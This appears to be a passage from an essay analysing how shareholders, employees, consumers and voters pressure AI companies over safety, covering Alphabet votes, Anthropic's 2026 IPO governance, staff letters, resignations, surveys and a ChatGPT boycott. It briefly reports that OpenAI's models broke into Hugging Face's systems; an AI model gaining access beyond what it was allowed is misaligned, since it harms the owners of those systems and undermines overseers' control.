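Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so a recount has to assume how Class B voted. If all 836 million Class B shares followed the board and opposed the proposal, they cast 8,358 million votes. With one vote per share, they would have cast only 836 million, reducing the total to 4,848 million and raising support to 31%. Leaving Class B out altogether would reduce the total to 4,013 million and put support among the other shares at about 38%.

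| Proposal at Alphabet, 2026 | Support as counted | With one vote per Class B share | Without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on AI training data | 12% | 31% | 38% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9% | 24% | 29% |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | 4% | 10% | 12% |
| Report on AI and water use | 1.5% | 4% | 5% |
| One vote per share | 31% | 79% | 96% |

The recounted figures are upper limits. If some Class B holders backed a proposal or didn't vote, other shareholders must have supported it less than the table shows.

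Insiders' extra votes kept the dual-class share system in place, since the proposal to end it would have passed easily without them. The AI proposals would have failed even without those votes. Up to 38% of outside investors' votes went to the most popular AI proposal, though the certified results make these investors look almost indifferent to AI risks. That proposal came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, so the concern isn't confined to investors who usually campaign on social issues.

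### Private pressure and refusal to invest

Large investors can often get a meeting with executives, and may prefer that to a public vote. Mishra mentions a coalition for ethical AI whose members managed over $8.5 trillion in February 2024. That is the total they manage, and nobody has threatened to withdraw it. Outsiders rarely learn what investors asked for in such meetings or whether it changed anything. Some of Anthropic's backers became involved in its dispute with the Pentagon in March 2026, but private pressure seldom becomes public like this.

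Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* describes this as the only proposal that can be said to have influenced the company, and says it did so before the vote. It may have, but Alphabet was also spending $91 billion a year on capital projects, many of them data centres, which gave the board other reasons to want such a committee.

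Refusing to invest has even less effect when plenty of other people want the shares. An investor who stays away lowers the price only to the level at which somebody else will buy, and funds that track a stock index have to buy whatever is in it. Anthropic had no trouble finding buyers when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised $81 billion after increasing the size of the offer, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

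### What Anthropic told investors

A lower share price raises the cost of capital, because the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If investors had demanded a 10% discount because of its safety commitments, it would have had to sell about 109 million more.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to value its shares less. Delaware law requires such a company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, and against its stated purpose, which for Anthropic is developing AI responsibly.

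Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that safety helps sell the product. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Fortune, describing "synergies" between the company's safety work and what its business customers want. To the extent that he is right, Anthropic would do that work even without a norm. But the argument applies only to safety that customers notice. A bank wants a model that doesn't invent figures or leak data, but has much less commercial interest in whether the model could help someone else make a biological weapon.

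According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic also warned in its October 2026 prospectus that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The possible consequences include investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for staff. Anthropic told investors it expects to keep speaking out anyway.

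Companies have a legal reason to make such warnings thorough, since investors can sue over a risk that a prospectus left out. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the filing lists harms as possible costs to Anthropic and covers little of how they would affect other people. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its public statements about AI risk could be used against it in court. A long list of dangers is therefore weak evidence that investors wanted Anthropic to be careful.

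In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the filing makes Anthropic look more like an ordinary company than it is, and that it plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. If he is right, Anthropic's management thought investors would rather hear about growth than about sacrifices for safety.

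Amodei was more forthright on the day trading began, when the company had already sold the shares. He said it would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

### What the share price can and cannot show

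Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

The price investors put on Anthropic reflects everything they know about the company, above all how fast its sales are growing, so we can't conclude from it that they accept caution, let alone like it. They might have valued a less cautious Anthropic 20% higher, or 20% lower because its customers would trust it less, and there is no such company to compare it with.

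The 17% rise is even less informative. It compares the closing price with the offer price, which a company and its banks choose and often set low enough to give buyers an early profit. The size of the rise also depended on timing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, and that Anthropic's shares lost most of their opening gain within about half an hour.

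An event study is a better method. Researchers estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then measure how far it departed from that pattern when news came out. If the market falls 2% and a share that usually moves in step with it falls 5%, the difference, called the abnormal return, is −3%. Averaging over many similar events helps to reduce the effect of unrelated news. The study of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance that found a fall of about 2% in founding members' shares used roughly this method.

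Applying the method to AI safety is difficult because many of the most important companies are private or only recently listed. Anthropic has traded only since November 2026, and OpenAI is still private, so an incident at OpenAI can affect share prices only indirectly, through companies such as its partner Microsoft. Alphabet is listed, but it gets over half its revenue from Google Search and related advertising, so a safety failure in one of its models may barely affect its share price. Companies also tend to announce safety measures together with new models or after accidents, which makes it hard to tell which news investors reacted to.

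Investors sometimes react strongly to a visible mistake. In February 2023 Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% in a day after Google's new chatbot, Bard, got a fact about a space telescope wrong in an advertisement. But Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its search engine, so investors may have worried less about the error than about Google falling behind. If so, their reaction would have given Google a reason to move faster.

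### Who can delay a release at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a new model's risk assessment is adequate and whether to release the model, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). If the case for release relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This makes it harder for executives to excuse a danger by pointing to competitors.

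The Trust is a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The Trust could appoint directors who would insist on a delay, but probably not in time to stop a launch planned for next week. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the head of a global health charity. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

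The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. So the founders are in the strongest position for now, and the Trust gains influence as they leave.

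Public shareholders have almost no say. According to the prospectus, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. They can sue to enforce the Trust's rules only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year beforehand and keep them until the case ends. The company expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a stake that size would cost something like $100 billion.

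These arrangements protect the founders' decisions, whether or not they are careful. Shareholders can't outvote Amodei and his colleagues if they want to hold back a model for six months or rush one out. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to shield them from outside pressure (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*).

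Investors seem used to having little control. In 2025, 41% of American IPOs had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that dual-class technology companies beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founders of the most promising companies can probably demand more control, so founders' extra votes may not have caused the better returns.

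Investors can still sell their shares, but a low share price hurts a company most when it needs to raise money. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before it went public. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it may soon have to persuade investors to fund it again.

### Why OpenAI put off its flotation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year. He told an interviewer that it would be "an ill-advised moment" given everything happening with safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had to be free to put its mission ahead of its business and its shareholders, and that he was happy to do its safety work as a private company.

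If Altman meant this, he expected public shareholders to make caution harder. But safety wasn't the only reason to wait. According to Ma, the *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay. One of its main considerations then was the stock market listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had risen sharply and then quickly fallen. Markets were still unsettled in September, and a chief executive would rather attribute a delay to responsibility than to a low share price.

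Private companies also have investors who want a return. While it stays private, OpenAI has no daily share price and avoids much of the disclosure required of listed companies, which makes it harder for outsiders to monitor. It doesn't have to publish anything like Anthropic's 69,800 words on risk.

### Accidents against delays

One view is that investors encourage safety because accidents are expensive. A serious failure can bring lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and shareholders lose money from all of these whether or not they care about responsible technology. This view fits the nuclear industry, where insurers took inspection grades into account, and the long list of legal risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

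The other view is that investors mostly reward speed, and most of the evidence so far fits this somewhat better. Shareholders have voted down AI proposals by wide margins. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, but its estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz, because traders had hoped for more.

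The same investor can reward some precautions and penalise others. Suppose that delaying a model by a month costs shareholders $1 billion, and that a serious failure would cost them $50 billion. A month of extra testing is worthwhile for them if it lowers the chance of failure by more than two percentage points. But if the failure would do $500 billion of damage in total, most of it to people who own no shares, the delay is worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance by more than 0.2 points. These figures are invented, but any harm to outsiders that shareholders don't pay for creates a similar gap between the caution that benefits shareholders and the caution that benefits society. Courts and regulators can narrow the gap by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

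Investors who own several rivals have a further reason to favour caution. In Han and colleagues' model of a race with a 60% risk of disaster, someone who owns both companies earns 2 if both are careful and only 1.2 if at least one skips safety. Someone who owns just one company earns most when that company skips safety and its rival is careful. Big fund managers are close to owning both, because they hold shares in most of the listed technology companies. They could ask all of those companies at once to test more carefully, though they might face the same antitrust accusations as the banks. They would also need more votes than they have. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside shareholder in Alphabet, has 2.5% of the votes there.

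## What can researchers and employees change?

Staff can put pressure on an AI company even without votes, because it can't train its next model without them. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals are keen to hire those who do. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them packages worth more than $100 million. Many have already changed employers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Staff also know things that outsiders can't learn from a system card, such as whether the company cut its testing short.

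Employees' most forceful use of their leverage so far had little to do with caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. Many of those employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale depended on the company surviving.

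Shares more often keep staff quiet. AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, which means employees must stay for a certain time to own them. Someone who resigns early in protest gives up their unvested shares, and someone who stays and criticises the company may lower the value of the shares they own. Confidentiality agreements also stop staff from describing the evidence that would make a warning convincing.

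A company can also replace people who leave with people who are less concerned about safety. Those who resign over safety were the most likely to object at the next launch, so their exit may make it easier for the company to be careless. They may also start a competitor, which makes the dilemma worse in Han and colleagues' model. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly over safety and now compete with it.

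### Project Maven, 2018

In 2017, Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018, employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and adopt a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 people signed the letter, a little under 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, and about a dozen resigned.

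In June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later, the company published AI principles that ruled out weapons but not all military work.

This is the best evidence that a staff protest changed what an AI company did. The employees asked for something specific and got most of it within about two months. The technology site Gizmodo reported that Greene had told staff the backlash was terrible for the company. The concession was also cheap. Press reports put the contract's initial value at between $9 million and $15 million, while Alphabet's revenue the year before had been about $111 billion. Some managers, however, hoped the contract would lead to much larger ones.

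The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles. Google employees had less success in April 2024, when they held sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. Google kept the contract and fired 28 people within days, and more soon afterwards. The sit-ins were more disruptive than a letter, which makes the two cases hard to compare, but far more money was also at stake.

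### The right to warn, 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused, risking shares that the *New York Times* later valued at about $1.7 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the terms, and within a week the company told former staff that it was releasing most of them from the promise and would not take their shares.

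On 4 June, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
- To provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- To support a culture of open criticism.
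- Not to punish staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI changed its terms before this letter came out, although people often credit the letter with the change. Piper's reporting and the anger it caused inside the company are a much better explanation. That reporting depended on people like Kokotajlo who were willing to give up money.

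The letter's own results are harder to trace. OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline it already had. Two years later, most of the companies in the AI Safety Index still had not published a whistleblowing policy. California has since given some staff legal protection against retaliation, which does more for them than a company's promise could. But lawmakers had several reasons to do that.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, which suggests that staff at the time expected bad consequences for people who criticised their employer or a company they might want to work for next.

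### *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026

Two years later, staff at several AI companies signed a statement about the dangers of their work. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total soon reached 1,171. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

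*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short signed statement, argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the American government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research.

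The headline of ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the request. The signatories wanted the means to slow down but did not say that anyone should use them yet. They also asked nothing of their employers, which is unusual for a protest. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. An employee who signs alongside the chief executive takes much less risk than the anonymous signatories of 2024 did.

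The companies said little publicly in response. According to 凤凰网's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Google said it was committed to developing AI safely, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some model evaluations that summer, but they said this was because of the break-ins.

The statement may have had more effect on what companies believe about each other. Schulman wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, and that he would like them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. In Bicchieri's terms, he was trying to create a normative expectation. Before July, an executive at Meta could only guess whether senior people at OpenAI thought the industry should be able to slow down, but afterwards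 the executive could see which of them had signed. A signature shows what someone thinks ought to be possible, but it is little evidence of whether their company would slow down if a rival did not.

### A resignation, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 13 September the figure was 169 million, which the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) put at 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

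In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because shares there start to vest after six. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which answers the suspicion that warnings of doom are advertising. He kept his shares in OpenAI, however.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what pressure to race would make it do later. His resignation is therefore good evidence of how an insider judged the incentives, but it did not expose a broken promise.

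Some colleagues supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, if paddo quotes him correctly.

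Within days Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower progress, and the heads of several rival companies said much the same. In it, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that this agreement came after the resignation, but little besides the timing connects them. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind, the faster pace of AI progress since about the summer and the break-in at Hugging Face, and neither is Coxon's resignation. He had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and took his essay's title from it. Anthropic had already said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.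 A plan to bring evaluators inside the company probably took longer than five days to work out. The resignation may well have affected when Amodei published and how many people paid attention, and perhaps how quickly Altman agreed.

Coxon was unimpressed by the result. In November he told an audience at Stanford that the companies give "lip service" to slowing down so that their staff don't leave in large numbers (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). If he is right, executives fear losing staff but have found that a statement is enough to keep them. He said he still feels unheard. He now thinks that protest aimed at companies achieves less than pressure on governments, and wants an enforced limit of 5% on the share of AI computing power that goes into training.

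He also told technically minded students that they had about a year to contribute at the leading companies before AI took over the research. Such a takeover would reduce their leverage as well as hurt their careers. A company whose models do most of its research loses much less when researchers quit, so the automation that worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* would also make them easier to ignore.

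### Persuading a company from the inside

Most staff who want a company to be more careful try to get a test added or a feature changed, rather than write an open letter. Two interview studies describe how these attempts go. Both cover people who work on AI ethics issues, such as fairness and transparency, at technology companies in general, so the findings may not fully apply to safety teams at frontier AI companies.

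For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff. Many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed refused to be recorded. One of the researchers worked at Google.

The interviewees seldom met open hostility. Engineers and product managers were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but senior managers did not give the ethics staff enough authority or resources to make use of that goodwill. Ali and colleagues describe three obstacles:

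- Companies organise their work around launches, so a concern that might delay one tends to go unaddressed.
- Companies reward what they can measure, and it is hard to put a number on a harm that did not happen.
- Frequent reorganisations break up the working relationships that ethics staff depend on, because they have to persuade people they can't instruct.

This is decoupling, as Meyer and Rowan described it, experienced by someone hired to prevent it. The company has published its principles and created the job, but the person in that job has to rely on diplomacy to get the principles followed. That puts the risk on the individual, whose standing at work could suffer for raising a problem. Ali and colleagues found that this risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds, who are among those AI ethics is supposed to protect.

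For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics in industry or had done so within the previous three years. The interviewees got practices adopted by making them routine, for example by adding a step to the release process, standardising documentation, or building a tool that any team could reuse. When the interviewees wanted to change a product, they argued that a new law would soon require the change or that the problem they wanted to fix made the product worse.

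Those arguments work only for some problems. If a speech recognition system often fails for people with a certain accent, an ethics team can present that as a defect, and the product team will probably fix it. If the system works perfectly but the ethics team worries that a government will use it to monitor phone calls, the team has no defect to report and perhaps no law to cite. Ahlawat and colleagues call the ethics work that remains "minimum viable ethics". The staff keep their influence by raising mainly the issues that the company already has a reason to care about.

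Laws like California's SB 53 should make safety staff more effective, since "the law requires it" is the argument Ahlawat and colleagues found to work. That argument would work best for whatever the law spells out, but SB 53 lets companies decide most of what their testing involves.

Both studies rely on people's accounts of their own workplaces, and neither could check whether the ignored recommendations were good. They may also have missed people who were content or afraid to talk. Still, the refusals suggest that confidentiality agreements hide ordinary disagreements as well as scandals.

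### What researchers think of the companies

Surveys give a broader view than letters, which only committed people sign. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States between August and October 2024 and found that 55% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 60% among experts at universities and 39% among those at private companies.

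The gap may exist because company staff know about careful work that academics never see, because people who distrust companies avoid working for them, or because being paid by a company makes it look more responsible. Even so, about two in five of the private-sector experts doubted that their own industry would behave well.

Earlier surveys found wide support for more safety work. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and about 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority than it did. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019 and found moderate trust in most Western technology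 companies but low trust in Facebook.

All of this predates the events of summer 2026. Like the 2023 expert survey, the surveys also measure personal opinion, so they can't show how many researchers would refuse to work on a launch they thought was reckless. Far fewer have resigned publicly than told Pew they lacked confidence.

### How little of the research is about responsibility

Researchers at companies also have some influence over what they study. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) measured how much of companies' AI research goes into responsible AI, meaning research on the ethical, social and legal sides of the technology. They compared about 680,000 papers from companies with AI patents, published between 2010 and 2022, to about 5.3 million from 100 leading American universities.

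Of the companies that had published AI research, 34.5% had published any on responsible AI. Leading AI companies produced much less responsible AI research than conventional AI research. They also produced less of it than leading universities, although a few matched the best universities. Their responsible AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and addressed moral questions and environmental effects less often.

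Ahmed and colleagues then looked for signs that companies used this research. They examined 32 million citations from American patents to scientific papers and found that companies' patents seldom cited work on responsible AI. This is weaker evidence than the publication counts, because a company that reads a paper on bias and decides not to release a product has no invention to patent.

The data end in 2022, before any company had published a safety framework. They cover thousands of ordinary companies as well as the few at the frontier, and they exclude work that wasn't peer reviewed, including much of what Anthropic publishes on its website, so the leading companies probably look better today than these figures suggest. Universities would struggle to make up for what companies neglect, because nearly 70% of people with AI PhDs go into industry, and those who stay in academia often can't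 reproduce or audit the largest models.

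## Does public opinion change what companies do?

Ordinary people can cancel a subscription or vote for politicians who promise to restrain the industry, even though they, like most universities, can't audit a large AI model. Companies have reason to care about both, because cancellations cost them money right away and those votes raise the chance of a new law that will cost them money later.

### Distrust alongside growing use

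Many Americans distrust AI companies but use their products anyway. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on a February Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 49% used chatbots and nearly two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly. The survey also asked about confidence in American companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026), and 59% had little or none, close to the 55% among the experts Pew surveyed in 2024. Even more people, 67%, doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively.

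In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and 24% had some or a lot. When asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% said yes and 9% said no. The question mentions a drawback, which makes the answer more informative than most, but slower development would not obviously affect the respondents themselves.

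*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October. In the survey, 76% of respondents said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 73% of those who used AI every day.

People can use a product and want stricter rules for it without being hypocritical. Someone who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool and makes the world hardly any safer, whereas a law would bind every company at once. So we can't conclude from the growth in use that people don't care about safety. But a company can gain customers even when it is widely distrusted.

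### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

The best test so far of whether customers will leave an AI company over its conduct came in late February 2026, when OpenAI took a Pentagon contract after Anthropic had refused the military's terms. Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread on Reddit and X. *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) reports that an Instagram account called quitGPT gained about 10,000 followers, by its operator's count. Following an account takes little effort, so data on what people did with the apps are better evidence.

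American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day, on Saturday 28 February, according to Sensor Tower estimates published in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Few people delete an app on a normal day, so even a large percentage rise can involve a small share of users. If one user in 2,000 usually deletes it each day (an invented figure), a 295% rise makes it about one in 500. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were down only 2% on the previous week.

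Claude gained much more than ChatGPT lost. Its American downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and in-app subscription revenue rose 28% and 25%. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time, though ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger. The Friday increase came before OpenAI announced its contract, so some new users were probably rewarding Anthropic, or just curious about a company in the news.

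Claude was already becoming more popular before the boycott. Fortune (2026) reported that it ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before its Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting adverts in ChatGPT, and had been in the top ten ever since. Sensor Tower's figures show a later climb, with Claude still outside the top 20 on 22 February. Whichever account is right, the advertising makes it harder to tell how much of the rise came from the boycott.

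Monthly data show whether the change lasted beyond a weekend. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a data brief on the seven leading chatbot apps, gives each app's share of daily users in March and says that the whole market grew 5% that month. Combining this with Apptopia's previous brief gives a rough count for each app, assuming that the 5% refers to daily users:

| App | February (whole market = 100) | March (whole market = 105) | Change |
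|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 42 | 40.6 | −1.4 |
| Gemini | 25 | 26.3 | +1.3 |
| Grok | 15.3 | 14.2 | −1.1 |
| Claude | 4 | 10.5 | +6.5 |

ChatGPT's net loss was therefore only about a fifth of Claude's gain. Many of Claude's new users must have been new to these apps or kept using their old one, unless OpenAI quickly replaced the people who left. It may have replaced some, since ChatGPT's downloads rose 8% in March. ChatGPT had also been losing about 2.5 percentage points of market share a month since August, mostly to Gemini, and its 3.3-point loss in March was only slightly larger.

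The boycott helped a small rival considerably but did little harm to the market leader. It was also a protest about war and politics, not about safety failures such as cutting short a test for biological weapons risks. Axios noted that some people cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a super PAC (a political spending group) that supports Donald Trump.

Grok provides better evidence of how customers respond to a lapse in safety practice. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, and Grok's share of daily users then rose from 8% in September to over 15% in February. Grok may have grown for reasons unrelated to safety, but the lack of a model card evidently didn't deter many people.

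### Would people pay for a safer model?

The rise in Claude's subscription revenue can't show whether its maker's reputation attracted customers, because Claude differs from ChatGPT in many other ways. A controlled experiment would offer people two versions of the same assistant that differ only in price and in whether an independent laboratory has tested them.

In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022), König, Wurster and Siewert asked people in Germany to choose between imaginary AI assistants with different features and prices. People would pay extra for an assistant that explained itself, but not for one that used less energy. An explanation helps the buyer, while saving energy mostly benefits others. Protection against catastrophic misuse is more like saving energy, so the result is discouraging, although the choices were hypothetical and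 the study did not cover safety.

Even a customer who is willing to pay for safety has trouble recognising it. Economists call something a "credence good" when the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it, as with a car repair that may not have been necessary. The safeguards chatbot users do notice are mostly refusals, which feel like defects when the request was innocent.

A careless company can advertise itself as safe just as easily as a careful one can. If customers can't tell the difference, the careful company can't charge more to recover the cost of its testing. Independent ratings could help customers judge which companies are safer, as crash-test ratings do for car buyers.

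Business customers are better placed to judge a model's safety. A bank can have its own security staff examine a model, demand test results in the contract, and refuse to buy without them. It also has more to lose if the model leaks data or misleads a client. Ganapini and Butalid (2025) argue in *Responsible AI as a Business Necessity* that companies with responsible practices gain an advantage when businesses choose suppliers. They cite a 2024 PwC survey in which 46% of executives named responsible AI as a top objective for achieving competitive advantage. However, theirs is an opinion piece, and the survey result doesn't show which suppliers the executives chose. Any such advantage is probably limited to the kinds of safety that customers notice, and the same limit applies to Amodei's claim that safety helps sell the product.

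### Voters and legislators before the midterms

Voters can put pressure on AI companies without judging any particular model if they persuade politicians that AI could win or lose them votes. By September 2026 this looked plausible. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle the issue well and the rest were split almost evenly, so a candidate could hope to win votes on AI without first overcoming the other party's reputation.

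*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that legislators began to act in the week after Jacob Coxon and other current and former AI company staff gave their warnings. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. A bipartisan bill to require a human-activated "kill switch" got new attention, as did the broader Frontier Act.

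None of this became law before the election. Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should "not smother American innovation". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until safeguards had passed. But the House left early and stayed away until after the election, according to McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026). In late September, only a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs seemed to have a plausible chance of passing before the election, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

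Public opinion alone doesn't explain the timing. In February, about as many people thought AI was moving too fast, but Congress showed no such urgency. The difference in September was that insiders gave dramatic warnings two months before an election. Public concern probably made those warnings politically useful but didn't start the rush by itself.

Candidates also paid for advertisements on the subject. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. According to the group, the most common themes were the cost of living and political corruption.

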